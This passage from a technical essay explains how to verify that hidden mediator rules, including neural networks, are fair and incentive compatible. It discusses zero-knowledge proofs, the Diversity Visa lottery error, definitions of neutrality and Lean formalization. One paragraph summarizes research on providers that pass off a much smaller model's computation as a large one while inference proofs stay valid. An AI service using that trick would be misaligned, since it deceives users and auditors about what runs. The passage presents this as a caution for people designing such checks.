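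Publishing the commitment early gives participants some protection. Kroll and colleagues imagine a corrupt tax authority that picks its victims first, guesses what their returns will contain, and writes an audit rule to match. It can't do this if it has to publish the commitment before it knows who will file what. But a mediator with the tilted rule could publish its commitment years ahead and still favour whoever takes Alice's seat. A rule can also single someone out without naming them. Extra weight on one postal code, gender and birth month may be enough, as Kroll and colleagues point out.

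"Accountable Algorithms" says that procedural regularity doesn't guarantee good policy, and it treats nondiscrimination as a separate, harder goal with less robust tools. It also notes that people who each check only their own decision can't detect discrimination, which shows up only when decisions about different people are compared.

Proofs about individual cases can close part of the gap between correct execution and fairness. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a lender could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The program computes the score twice, and the proof covers both runs. This is good evidence of fair treatment for that applicant, but not for other applicants.

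### The visa lottery that didn't draw at random

The US Diversity Visa lottery lets people from countries with few recent immigrants apply for permanent residence. The State Department selects about 100,000 winners a year, who can apply for one of 50,000 visas. Its regulations require it to number the entries from each region, have a computer put them in random order, and take as many as it needs from the top.

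For the 2012 lottery, people entered online over thirty days in October and November 2010, and the department posted the results on May 1, 2011. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Smirnov v. Clinton* (2012), the appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, the department's new program for the random step had a significant error: "it didn't randomize". It took entries in the order the database had numbered them, which was nearly the order of arrival. As a result, 98% of the winning entries came from the first two days. A random draw would have taken about 7% from those days if entries had arrived evenly. The other winning entries came from later days because the database left gaps on the hard drives when entries came in too fast, and later filled them with newer entries.

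The State Department's own statements agree with this account. Its *Important Notice regarding the 2012 Diversity Visa Program* (2011) blamed a computer error and voided the results because they "did not represent a fair, random selection". The department's Office of Inspector General's *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (2011) traced the problem to a coding error in a program a contractor had written to replace commercial software that had worked for years. The faulty program passed the contractor's tests, which checked only whether each region's limit and the total number of winners were correct.

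The computer executed the code correctly. If the department had committed to this program and published an execution proof, the proof would have been valid. A fair seed would have made no difference, because the selection didn't depend on it. Kroll and colleagues use this lottery as their main case and propose a redesign with commitments, a zero-knowledge proof and a public source of randomness. They add that an oversight body should check whether the committed source code implements the policy in the statute, which is the only part of their design that would have caught the error.

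The error came to light because people compared results. According to *Smirnov v. Clinton*, an earlier ruling in the same case by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, almost two million entrants looked up their results before the department closed the site on May 5, and 22,316 learned they had won. A winner who had applied on October 5 saw an ordinary winning notice. The department learned of the problem from public comments about when the winners had applied.

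Some of these winners sued to keep their places, arguing that they had followed the rules. The district court answered that everyone else who entered on time had followed them too, and that Congress had meant all of them to have an equal chance. The appeals court agreed that the department could void the draw, because the regulation required a random order and the program hadn't produced one. Both courts compared the program with the rule the government had announced, so proof that the code had run as written wouldn't have helped the winners.

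### Misreadings and warnings

Published descriptions of execution proofs sometimes overstate what the proofs establish. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) quotes two reference pages from the cryptocurrency industry, one by the hardware-wallet maker Ledger and one by the data provider CoinGecko, that present a proof of language-model inference as confirming details such as the model's size and parameters. The paper shows that a provider can declare a large network and choose weights for it that require only the work of a much smaller one. Every proof remains valid, because the output is what the committed weights produce. Treating a proof of execution as a proof of fairness involves the same mistake, which is to credit the proof with a fact about the weights that the proved statement doesn't contain.

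In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs a system for a funding agency that scores proposals with a language model and wants to keep its scoring criteria secret. The system uses remote attestation, in which a processor signs a record of the software loaded into a protected part of its memory. This hardware substitute for an execution proof needs much less computation, but participants have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attestation shows that the approved model and criteria processed the unaltered proposal, and that nobody changed the score afterwards, but Bicakci warns that it "does not prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct".

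The warning matters here because earlier research cited by Bicakci found that language models' scores vary systematically with a proposal's length, its framing and signals about the applicant's institution. A model that favours famous universities would still pass attestation on every proposal. Bicakci therefore asks for bias analyses, model audits and human review panels in addition to attestation.

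### Would publishing the weights settle it?

If hidden weights are the problem, the operator could publish them. As Sanjaya and colleagues note, users could then rerun the model and check the answer themselves, which would make the execution proof unnecessary in many cases. Publication would settle nearly every question about a rule as small as the ones in Chicken, because anyone can read off three probabilities, check two inequalities and see whether x equals y. A careful reader of the code might also notice that a visa program never shuffles its entries.

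Publishing a large neural network gives the participants billions of numbers but doesn't show them whether its rule is fair. Brânzei and Procaccia note in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) that examining a mechanism's specification to check whether it rewards honesty is typically extremely hard and can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question in every case. The question is decidable for a network of fixed size with a finite set of inputs, since one could in principle try them all. But if two participants each report eight 8-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of reports, which is too many to try.

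Kroll and colleagues point out that even when an authority publishes its rule, people can doubt that it used the rule in their own case. If the rule involves a random draw, they can't tell whether the authority kept redrawing until it liked the result.

Publishing the weights can even make things worse. Bicakci's funding agency keeps its criteria secret so that applicants can't write for the model instead of doing good science. Similarly, if a mediator's rule rewards some lies, anyone with the weights can search for the most profitable one. Publication is much safer in this respect if the rule is incentive compatible, because then no lie is profitable. An operator who wants to publish the weights therefore has more reason to check the incentives first.

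Even when the rule does reward honesty, people may not believe it. Barthe and colleagues cite a study of school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials urged parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it, and they commonly followed their own mistaken theories of how the system worked. In an Israeli system that matches psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, although honesty was the best strategy. Barthe and colleagues propose giving participants a formal, computer-checkable proof that honesty is their best strategy, so that they don't have to study the mechanism or trust the operator.

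### Are execution proofs useless, then?

Proofs of correct execution are designed to catch a service that swaps models, and they do that job. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) explains that they don't address how the model's weights were obtained. They also weren't designed to prove fairness, so it would be unreasonable to dismiss them for not doing so.

They also tie a fairness check to the rule that the mediator actually runs. Kroll and colleagues give an example from electronic voting, where this link has been missing. Many US jurisdictions allow only certified software in polling places, but in many cases officials have installed uncertified updates, so the certification did not cover the software that voters used.

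The same cryptography can also prove things about the rule if the operator applies it to a program that tests the rule. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit, in which a provider first commits to its weights and training data. Auditors can later choose a function of the committed data and receive its value with a proof that the provider computed it correctly. For Chicken, the function could be Alice's average payoff minus Bob's, which is 0 for the announced rule and 2 for the tilted one. This is still a proof of correct execution, but it covers the test instead of the rule, and somebody still has to choose the right test.

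Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), goes further and presents a theorem that mechanism design and cryptographic verification are jointly necessary. Its assumptions don't fit AI mediators, and part of it doesn't hold up. In Guo's model, AI agents bid for tasks and then carry them out, and the proofs check the agents' work rather than the mediator's conduct. The argument for verification is sound in that setting, because an agent can bid honestly and still substitute a computation that takes less computing power if nobody can detect it. However, the size of the loss that Guo derives assumes a one-off market in which every agent cheats on every task. Guo acknowledges this and notes that reputation and spot checks would reduce the loss.

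The argument for mechanism design is weaker. Let n be the number of agents, ε the probability that an agent misreports, and V the value of the most valuable task. Without a mechanism, the worst-case loss is on the order of n · ε · V. With both safeguards, Guo's proof gives a bound of n · ε · V plus a negligible term for forged proofs, but the final statement omits the n. With the n restored, the bound is of the same order as the loss without a mechanism, so the theorem doesn't show that the mechanism helps. For three agents and the thesis's figure of ε = 0.16, n · ε · V is 0.48V in both cases. The thesis also gives two incompatible values for the combined loss, about 0.16V in one place and less than 10⁻³⁶V in another.

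Guo measures only the total value of the completed work, and says that welfare with fairness constraints would need a separate analysis. The theorem therefore can't show that a fair mediator needs both safeguards, but the game of Chicken does show this. Bob loses out under the tilted rule even though every run has a valid proof. Without execution proofs, he also loses out under the announced rule whenever the operator quietly replaces a draw that favours him with one that favours Alice.

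## Turning a promise in words into a checkable property

Suppose the operator of the Chicken mediator announces, "The mediator is neutral and no one gains by ignoring it." To prove this about a hidden rule, the operator needs a specification, a formal statement of what the rule has to satisfy. The comparison of the three rules used one specification, with x = y for neutrality and two inequalities for obedience. But the announcement has other reasonable readings, and the rule (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) fails under some of them.

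### What counts as gaining by ignoring the mediator?

A driver who literally ignores the mediator picks an action in advance and sticks to it whatever she hears. If no participant can gain by doing this while the others obey, the rule is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Correlated equilibrium is more demanding because it also requires that no participant can gain by listening to the recommendation and then doing something else.

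In Chicken the two coincide, since always daring differs from obeying only when the recommendation is "Yield". With three actions they can differ. Suppose a navigation mediator sends a driver to the north road or the south road with equal probability, depending on where it sends everybody else. Obeying is always worth 5 to her, and taking the other road is worth 0. There is also a shortcut, which is worth 6 when she hears "North" and 0 when she hears "South". Always taking the shortcut averages 3, so she doesn't gain by ignoring the mediator, but she does gain if she takes the shortcut only when she hears "North", because she then gets 6 instead of 5.

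The specification must also state what each participant believes about the others. The obedience constraint assumes that everyone else obeys. In Chicken, suppose Alice hears "Dare" under the announced rule and thinks Bob will comply with his "Yield" with probability c. Daring is worth 7c to her and yielding is worth 6c + 2(1 − c), so she should dare only if c is at least 2/3. The subjects in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment followed about 75% of the good recommendations, which is not far above that threshold. A stricter specification could require obedience to be best whatever the other driver does. No rule for Chicken can meet it, because each driver's best move is the opposite of the other's.

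If the drivers can plan together, they can agree to yield no matter what they hear, and each gets 6 instead of 5. The announced rule therefore fails a test that allows joint deviations. Every other neutral equilibrium of the game also fails, since none gives the drivers more than 5.25 each. A milder test counts only agreements that the parties would keep. The agreement to yield wouldn't count, because each driver would break it by daring.

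The check needs a tolerance for small errors, usually written ε. The best equal split, with x = y = 1/4 and z = 1/2, satisfies the obedience constraints with equality. If rounding in a neural network turns these probabilities into 0.249, 0.249 and 0.502, each driver can gain 0.004 on average by daring. The rule then fails the check if ε = 0 but passes if ε = 0.01.

Readers can easily overlook whether ε limits the average gain or the gain on each recommendation. Take the rule x = 0.99, y = 0, z = 0.01. Alice hears "Yield" once in a hundred draws, and each time Bob is about to yield too, so she gains 1 by daring. Her average gain is 0.01, so with ε = 0.01 the rule passes if the limit applies to the average but fails badly if it applies to each recommendation.

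The announcement doesn't cover lying, so if participants report private information, the operator has to promise a communication equilibrium, or at least incentive compatibility. Incentive compatibility has two common versions. Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility means that honesty is best whatever the others report. Bayesian incentive compatibility means that honesty is best on average, given a participant's beliefs about the others and provided that the others report honestly.

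Myerson's repaired trading plan shows how much the second version depends on beliefs. Let q be the probability that the buyer values the object at $100. A seller who values it at $0 expects 50q + 16.67(1 − q) dollars from honesty and 66.67q dollars from claiming to value it at $80. Honesty is at least as good only if q ≤ 1/2, and Myerson's example assumes exactly 1/2. Under the same plan, a seller who believes that q is 0.6 expects $36.67 from honesty and $40 from lying.

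### Whose payoffs?

All of these tests use the payoff table, and the operator has to get that table from somewhere. Suppose daring against a driver who yields is worth t instead of 7. Averaged over all draws of the announced rule, obeying "Yield" contributes (2 + 6)/3 to a driver's payoff and daring instead contributes (0 + t)/3. He obeys only if

t ≤ 8.

At t = 9, the driver gains 1/3 on average by disobeying, or 1/2 each time he hears "Yield". He is in more of a hurry than the operator assumed, but the program hasn't changed, and the operator could still prove the same things about how it runs.

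The same goes for the other entries. If a crash is worth c instead of 0, the condition becomes t + c ≤ 8, so a driver who minds crashes a little less and is in a little more of a hurry can fail it. The best equal split is even more fragile. With a crash still worth 0, it is an equilibrium only if t ≤ 7, and 7 is the assumed value, so any increase in t breaks it.

A better specification therefore covers a range of payoffs. If a crash is worth 0, the announced rule is an equilibrium for every t from 6 to 8. Below 6, a driver who hears "Dare" would rather yield. If the operator proves this, each driver can check whether the condition fits his own situation. Fewer rules satisfy the specification as the range widens, and a rule that works for very different drivers may have a lower average payoff. If drivers differ a lot, the mediator may do better to ask them how much of a hurry they are in,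 but then it needs to give them a reason to answer honestly.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

So far, neutrality has meant that swapping the participants' identities swaps their treatment. Someone told that a mediator is neutral might instead expect it to give both sides the same average payoff, or the same gain over what they would get without an agreement. Chicken has symmetric payoffs, so x = y satisfies all three definitions. When the participants' situations differ, the definitions can require different rules.

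Suppose Alice and Bob each choose which of two trade fairs to attend, one in Alice's home city and one in Bob's. Each cell gives Alice's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Bob goes to Alice's city | Bob goes to Bob's city |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice goes to Alice's city** | 10, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Alice goes to Bob's city** | 3, 1 | 4, 6 |

The mediator sends both to Alice's city with probability x and both to Bob's city otherwise. Neither gains by going to the other fair alone, so every value of x gives a correlated equilibrium. Alice's average payoff is 4 + 6x and Bob's is 6 − 4x. If they fail to agree and go to different fairs, Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 1.

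| Meaning of "neutral" | x | Average payoffs (Alice, Bob) | Gains over no agreement (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets the home fair equally often | 0.5 | 7, 4 | 4, 3 |
| Equal average payoffs | 0.2 | 5.2, 5.2 | 2.2, 4.2 |
| Equal gains over no agreement | 0.4 | 6.4, 4.4 | 3.4, 3.4 |

Each rule meets one definition and fails the other two. An operator using any of these rules could truthfully claim to be neutral, and an operator who chooses the rule first can probably find a definition that fits it.

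The definitions also need different information. Equal treatment can be checked without knowing the payoffs, as long as there is agreement that Alice's home fair corresponds to Bob's. Equal average payoffs require a common scale, such as money. Doubling all of Bob's payoffs leaves his incentives unchanged, because both sides of each of his obedience constraints double, but it raises the value of x that equalizes the average payoffs from 0.2 to about 0.57.

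Whether gains are equal depends on what would happen without an agreement, and people can disagree about that too. The table assumes that Alice and Bob would go to different fairs. Bob might argue that Alice would have given in and come to his city, giving her 4 and him 6. If gains are measured from that outcome, the only rule that makes them equal sends both to Bob's city every time.

If the participants report their payoffs to the mediator, the swap test excludes only favouritism based on names. A rule that computes x from the reports to equalize average payoffs passes the test, because if Alice and Bob exchanged reports, it would exchange their outcomes. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which differences between participants justify different treatment and which belong to their identity. The audit rule that targets a postal code and a birth month raises the same problem,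 because it treats everyone with the same details alike.

### Do people agree on what to prove?

Canetti and colleagues remark that a main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in practice is that it is often unclear exactly what statement people want proved. This is a bigger problem when the rule is hidden. A driver for whom daring is worth 9 can put that number into the inequality herself if the three probabilities are public, but if they are hidden, she has to rely on whichever statement the operator chooses to prove.

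Canetti and colleagues argue that mechanism design is an exception, because there is wide consensus on the formal statements of interest. These are incentive compatibility and individual rationality. Individual rationality means that nobody does worse by taking part than by staying out.

This is convincing for their seller with a hidden price. The buyer pays that price rather than her own offer, so she has no reason to misstate the most she would pay, whatever she believes about the seller. She is the only buyer, so she doesn't have to guess how others will behave. Even here, the general framework requires choosing a version of incentive compatibility. Its formal definitions use the dominant-strategy version, which Myerson's repaired plan fails.

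The argument is weaker for a mediator that recommends actions. Game theorists agree on the form of the obedience constraint, which is an inequality, and an operator who has settled on a game and on correlated equilibrium knows exactly what to prove. But someone has to estimate the payoffs that go into the inequality, because the payoff from daring, for example, depends on the drivers' lives and not on the mediator's program. For neutrality, there is no agreed inequality, as the trade fairs show.

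Canetti and colleagues suggest that their method could also prove forms of fairness in voting, and that a firm could prove to a regulator that its mechanism obeys the law. They add that this works only if someone can state the property precisely. Sometimes that is too hard or too expensive, or the regulator cares about the spirit of a rule rather than its letter. In such cases, they write, there may be no alternative to "eyeballing" the mechanism directly.

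### Equal treatment in Google's ad auctions

As an example for regulators, Canetti and colleagues cite a claim from an antitrust lawsuit that Google tweaked reserve prices, the minimum prices in its advertising auctions. This would be an excellent test case for a specification if a court had found that Google ran a different auction from the one it announced, but no court has found that so far.

According to Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026), a federal judge in Virginia found that Google had illegally monopolized two advertising technology markets, and a judge in New York is letting publishers seek damages for the same conduct. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that the Virginia judge also found that some Google policies manipulated auctions in the company's favour. That finding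 doesn't establish that the announced rule was false, because a publicly known policy can still favour its author.

The claims about deception are in a separate case in Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025) reports that a judge there allowed 15 states to take claims of deceptive trade practices to a jury. A month later, the court postponed the trial until a final judgment in Virginia (Berg, 2025, *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*). The Virginia judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2026, so whether Google misdescribed its auctions is still a question for a jury.

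The Virginia remedies are more useful here because they include a promise of neutrality that somebody now has to make precise. According to Montoya, Google's ad server, which publishers use to sell their ad space, must work with rival exchanges the same way it works with Google's own exchange, AdX. This is close to the swap definition, in that if AdX and a rival changed places, the server should treat each as it had treated the other.

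Google's tool for buying ads also must not steer bids to AdX, unless advertisers instruct it to in order to meet their goals for return on investment. A formal version would have to define what counts as such an instruction and list the differences between exchanges, such as fees or speed, that are allowed to affect where a bid goes. Without that list, a technical committee couldn't tell whether AdX wins more bids because it is better or because Google favours it. Equal treatment in this sense doesn't promise equal revenue, just as x = 0.5 didn't give Alice and Bob equal payoffs.

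The court has left enforcement to a monitor and a technical committee for six years. Rijo (2026) reports in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* that the court refused to make Google publish the ad server's auction logic as open-source code. A proof about a hidden rule would in principle suit this situation well, since Google could keep the code secret and still prove that it treats exchanges alike. Someone would first have to define "alike" in writing before Google could prove it.

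### Checking the translation

Once the participants have agreed on what they mean, someone has to write it in mathematics or code, and may make mistakes in doing so. As a simple safeguard, the participants can agree in advance on some example rules and a verdict on each, then check that the formal specification gives the same verdicts. For Chicken, the list might look like this, where w is the probability that the mediator tells both drivers to dare.

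| Example rule | Agreed verdict | Mistake that the example exposes |
|---|---|---|
| x = y = 0.1, z = 0.8 | reject: both gain by daring | "some" instead of "every" alternative action |
| x = y = 0.25, z = 0.5 | accept | ">" instead of "≥" |
| x = 0.6, y = z = 0.2, with t = 9 for Alice only | reject: Alice gains by daring | Alice's and Bob's payoffs exchanged |
| w = 0.1, x = y = z = 0.3 | reject: it orders crashes | no ban on crashes |

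The first mistake is writing "some" instead of "every" in the specification. Obeying the recommendation must be at least as good as every alternative. If it only has to be at least as good as some action, every rule passes, because the recommended action is always at least as good as itself.

The third example catches accidental swaps of the two drivers' payoffs, which no game with symmetric payoffs can reveal. With t = 9 for Alice, her condition is 2y ≥ 3z, and the rule fails it because 2y = 0.4 and 3z = 0.6. If the check mistakenly uses her payoff in Bob's inequality, the conditions become 2x ≥ 3z and 2y ≥ z, and the rule passes both. In the original game the drivers have the same payoffs, so swapping them changes nothing.

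The last example shows a gap in the announcement, which includes no promise to prevent collisions. The rule treats the drivers alike. A driver who hears "Yield" does better by yielding, and one who hears "Dare" does slightly better by daring, since the other will yield three times out of four. The mediator is therefore neutral and no one gains by ignoring it, yet drivers who follow it collide in one draw out of ten.

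Another safeguard is to have two people formalize the promise separately and compare the results. For a small game with a fixed payoff table, both versions will usually consist of linear inequalities in the probabilities. A standard solver can then check whether both versions accept the same rules and, if not, produce a rule that only one accepts. The participants can decide whether they meant the promise to allow that rule, and add the rule to their list.

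For more complicated properties, the author can write the specification in a formal language such as Lean. Lean checks that a statement is well formed and that a proof proves it, but it can't check that the statement is the one its author intended. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often a well-formed statement differs from the intended one. They had AI systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. They accepted a translation if it compiled, meaning that Lean found it well formed, and two language models both judged that it matched the original.

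An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of the statements had translations that also passed the check of meaning. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed this check, and confirmed 54 as real errors. Revising drafts in response to Lean's error messages helped the agent produce many more translations that compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the check of meaning.

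Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each passed on 83% of the statements at the first attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. A closer review classified only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as wrong, so most of the rejections were the judge's errors. AI translation of carefully worded mathematics has become fairly reliable. The word "neutral" in an announcement is harder to translate, because even a perfect translator would have to ask which meaning the operator intended.

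Even textbook statements leave things out. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of their 227 statements as false as written or missing context. Pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of the translations they judged. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". This is false for the empty set, which mathematicians silently exclude, so a translation into Lean has to add that the set isn't empty. The missing ban on crashes is the same kind of omission. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of an AI system's formalizations changed the meaning.

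Researchers have developed several checks that would also suit a mediator's specification. Zhang and colleagues tested whether two translations of the same statement were equivalent by searching for a Lean proof that each implies the other. They found such proofs for 113 of 183 pairs, including 67 written differently. The other 70 remained undecided, because the search can fail even when two statements are equivalent. Agreement between two AI translators is weaker evidence of a correct translation than it seems, since different language models tend to make similar mistakes.

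*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) uses automatic searches for counterexamples and for vacuous statements, whose assumptions can never all hold. If a typing error makes a mediator's specification apply only to drivers whose t is above 8 and below 6, it applies to no drivers, so every rule satisfies it and a valid proof establishes nothing. According to the paper, finding many defects still requires an understanding of the subject. *FaithSieve* (2026) has a language model go through a checklist that includes whether the formal version has the right objects, the right direction of implication and the right order of "for every" and "there exists".

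*Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) describes an easily copied test, which changes one number in the informal text and checks whether the formal version changes too. If the operator of the Chicken mediator replaces 7 with 9 in the payoff table, the condition for Alice should change from 2y ≥ z to 2y ≥ 3z. If the condition stays the same, the specification isn't using the payoffs the participants agreed on.

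## Proving the incentive properties of an explicit rule

Once the participants accept a specification, somebody has to check the rule against it. This is easiest when the rule is public and short enough to write out as a table with the probability of every joint recommendation. The check is then plain arithmetic. In Chicken it took four inequalities. In general, a mediator can recommend any of m actions to a player, who can switch to any of the m − 1 others, so a game with n players has

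n · m · (m − 1)

obedience constraints. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, write each of them as a single sum that must not be negative. Every term is the probability of a joint recommendation times what the player would lose by switching.

With ten players and five actions each, there are 200 inequalities. Each one sums over the 5⁹ (about 1.95 million) combinations of what the other nine players might hear. The whole check has about 390 million terms, which a laptop can add up in seconds. As players are added, the number of inequalities grows linearly, but the number of terms in each grows exponentially.

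| Players, with five actions each | Inequalities | Terms in each inequality | Probabilities in the rule's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 200 | 1.95 million | 9.8 million |
| 20 | 400 | 19 trillion | 95 trillion |

For small games, a computer can find a rule as well as check one. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, explains that the constraints are linear, so standard methods can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, or the one that does best on any other linear objective. The time this takes is polynomial in the number of outcomes, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. This helps little with twenty players, since the table alone would fill about 760 terabytes.

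### Large games with short descriptions

Most large games that people care about have a simple structure. Suppose twenty drivers each choose one of five roads, and the travel time on a road depends only on how many of them take it. One hundred travel times, one for each road and each possible number of drivers on it, describe this game completely. If the mediator's rule also has a short description, checking its incentive properties can be quick.

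For example, the rule might use only a short list of joint recommendations. Jiang and Leyton-Brown cite a result that every game has a correlated equilibrium with at most 1 + n · m · (m − 1) joint recommendations, which is 201 for ten players with five actions each and 401 for twenty. Each joint recommendation appears in only n · (m − 1) inequalities, because each of the n players is told one action and could switch to m − 1 others. For the twenty drivers, the check has at most 401 · 80 = 32,080 terms.

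A rule can also produce every combination of road assignments and still be easy to check. Suppose the mediator flips a coin and then picks a road for each driver independently, using one set of probabilities for heads and another for tails. Two hundred probabilities describe this rule. Checking it requires each driver's expected travel time when the others are assigned independently, which a computer can calculate by adding the other drivers one at a time. Jiang and Leyton-Brown list several families of games in which such expected payoffs are easy to calculate, including those in which each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours.

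A computer can also find a correlated equilibrium in such games in polynomial time, but finding an exact one was harder than expected. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's 2008 algorithm returned mixtures of independent draws, like the coin-flip rule. Two years later, Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found a game with three players and two actions in which the only equilibrium of the kind the algorithm looks for has irrational probabilities. Rounding them leaves some player a tiny gain from disobeying, so the rounded version fails a specification with ε = 0. Jiang and Leyton-Brown changed the algorithm to return a short list of joint recommendations with rational probabilities, which satisfies the constraints exactly. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) extends exact computation to games with several moves, for a version of correlated equilibrium that limits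 how players can deviate.

These algorithms return some equilibrium, which need not be neutral or give good payoffs. They also don't help with a rule that already exists in a form nobody can summarize, such as a neural network.

Private information gives a participant more ways to deviate, because they can misreport and then follow any plan for reacting to the recommendations. With five actions, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 such plans for each false report. The reaction to one recommendation doesn't affect the payoff after another, so the checker can find the best reaction to each separately, which takes 25 expected payoffs instead of 3,125. A more serious problem is that people may report prices or values from a range too large to list in a table.

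### Machine-checked proofs for rules written as code

A proof can cover infinitely many reports at once. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Let v be what the item is worth to Alice and h the highest bid from anyone else. If she bids v, she gains v − h when v is above h, and 0 otherwise. If she bids anything else, she also gains either v − h or 0, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Bidding honestly therefore gets her the larger of the two, whatever the item is worth to her and whatever the others bid.

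Barthe and colleagues use a computer to check arguments of this kind. In their programming language, HOARe², the programmer can write the comparison between an honest run and any other run into the program as a condition. Their tool turns such conditions into logical formulas and passes them to automatic solvers.

Their main example, a procedure by Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian, is much harder. It wraps around any algorithm for choosing outcomes and makes that algorithm Bayesian incentive compatible. Before a participant's report reaches the algorithm, the procedure replaces it as follows.

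1. Draw several imaginary participants from the known distribution of private information, and put the real participant's report in a random place among them.
2. Draw an equal number of substitute reports from the same distribution.
3. For every imaginary or real participant and every substitute, calculate how well that participant would do on average if the algorithm received that substitute.
4. Match participants to substitutes with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalizes the second-price auction. It picks the matching with the highest total value and sets payments that make honesty optimal.
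5. Give the algorithm the substitute that was matched with the real participant.

The third step assumes that everyone else's substitutes follow the original distribution. This holds because an honest participant looks like another random draw, so picking one of the matched pairs at random yields a random substitute.

The solvers proved every formula except three. Barthe and colleagues proved two routine ones by hand in the proof assistant Coq. For the third, the claim about the distribution of substitutes, they used another proof assistant, EasyCrypt, to rewrite the program in small equivalent steps until only one random draw was left. Their work included the first machine-checked proof that VCG rewards honesty.

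Since the proof doesn't depend on the algorithm inside, an operator could wrap a rule that rewards lying to get one that doesn't. But the operator must be able to charge payments and know the distribution of private information. The proof is for an idealized version, in which the computer calculates the averages in the third step exactly.

Barthe and colleagues distinguish between constructing a proof and checking it. Constructing one can be a research project, but the operator does this only once per rule, and each participant's computer can then check the proof quickly. They found that the difficulty depends on the complexity of the proof rather than that of the mechanism.

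### Lean libraries written with AI

Language models have since made formal proofs much easier to produce. In June 2026, two projects independently released Lean libraries for economics under the same name. In *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), experts specify the definitions and AI tools help with the proofs. This library has more than 1,300 theorems, including results on second-price auctions, VCG and Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction.

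Garg (2026) had an AI agent do almost all the work on a separate *EconCSLib*. By July, the agent had formalized 20 research papers in full, and the library had grown to nearly a million lines of Lean, none of which Garg wrote. At standard prices, the computing for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,400. The agent found no fatal mistakes in the papers, but it found missing assumptions and replaced incorrect proofs of some true theorems.

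A formal proof costs around $1,000 per paper, so cost is no longer a good reason for the operator of an important mediator to skip one. The weak point is that the theorem may be the wrong one. Garg reports that most errors arise in translating the paper's statements into Lean. A typical error is to assume in the statement something the proof was supposed to establish. An extreme case for a mediator would be the theorem "If no participant gains by lying, then honesty is an equilibrium", which Lean would accept for any rule.

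To catch such errors, Garg has one language model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and another compare the translation with the paper's original statement. The same AI system does the formalizing and the judging, so it may repeat its mistakes. People have checked only a few translations. Garg admits he can't easily tell whether the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method, is right.

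Bei and colleagues put more human effort into the definitions, and their library is less than a twentieth the size. This tradeoff seems better for a mediator, because the participants need somebody to read the definitions of the reports, payoffs and rule, and the statement of the theorem, which together might fit on a few pages, but nobody has to read the proof.

Participants should also ask what the operator left out. *Computing Multi-Slot First-Price Pacing Equilibria at Scale via Entropic Smoothing* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, sets a good example. Lean checked the proof of every theorem in its main sections, and an appendix lists the claims that Lean didn't check. One is that the algorithm's numerical method converges, for which the paper cites earlier work. Lean has therefore verified the properties of the equilibrium but not that the program reaches it.

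As with an audit, an execution proof can show that the mediator runs the rule in the theorem. Another solution is to generate the running code from the verified definition. Caminati, Kerber, Lange and Rowat did this for VCG auctions, in earlier work that Barthe and colleagues describe, but they proved only basic properties, such as that prices are never negative, and nothing about incentives.

### Two proofs about one hidden rule

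An ordinary formal proof reveals the rule that it is about. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023), in *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, showed how to avoid this. The 2026 version, *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, sets out the protocol in these steps:

1. A public source supplies random numbers for the cryptography, like g and h in the example of the sealed price.
2. The operator publishes a commitment to the rule, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule has the promised incentive properties.
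3. The participants check this proof.
4. The participants submit their reports.
5. If the rule is randomized, a public source supplies the seed.
6. The operator announces the outcome, together with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule gives this outcome for these reports and this seed.
7. The participants check the second proof.

The operator gives one property proof per rule and one execution proof per run. The property proof, given in step 2 before anyone reports, covers every possible report. Its witness is the rule's description and a formal proof, for example in Lean, that the rule has the property. The execution proof, given in step 6, covers one set of reports, and its witness is the rule's description and a record of the run. Both proofs refer to the same commitment, so the participants know that the rule with the proven incentive property produced their outcome.

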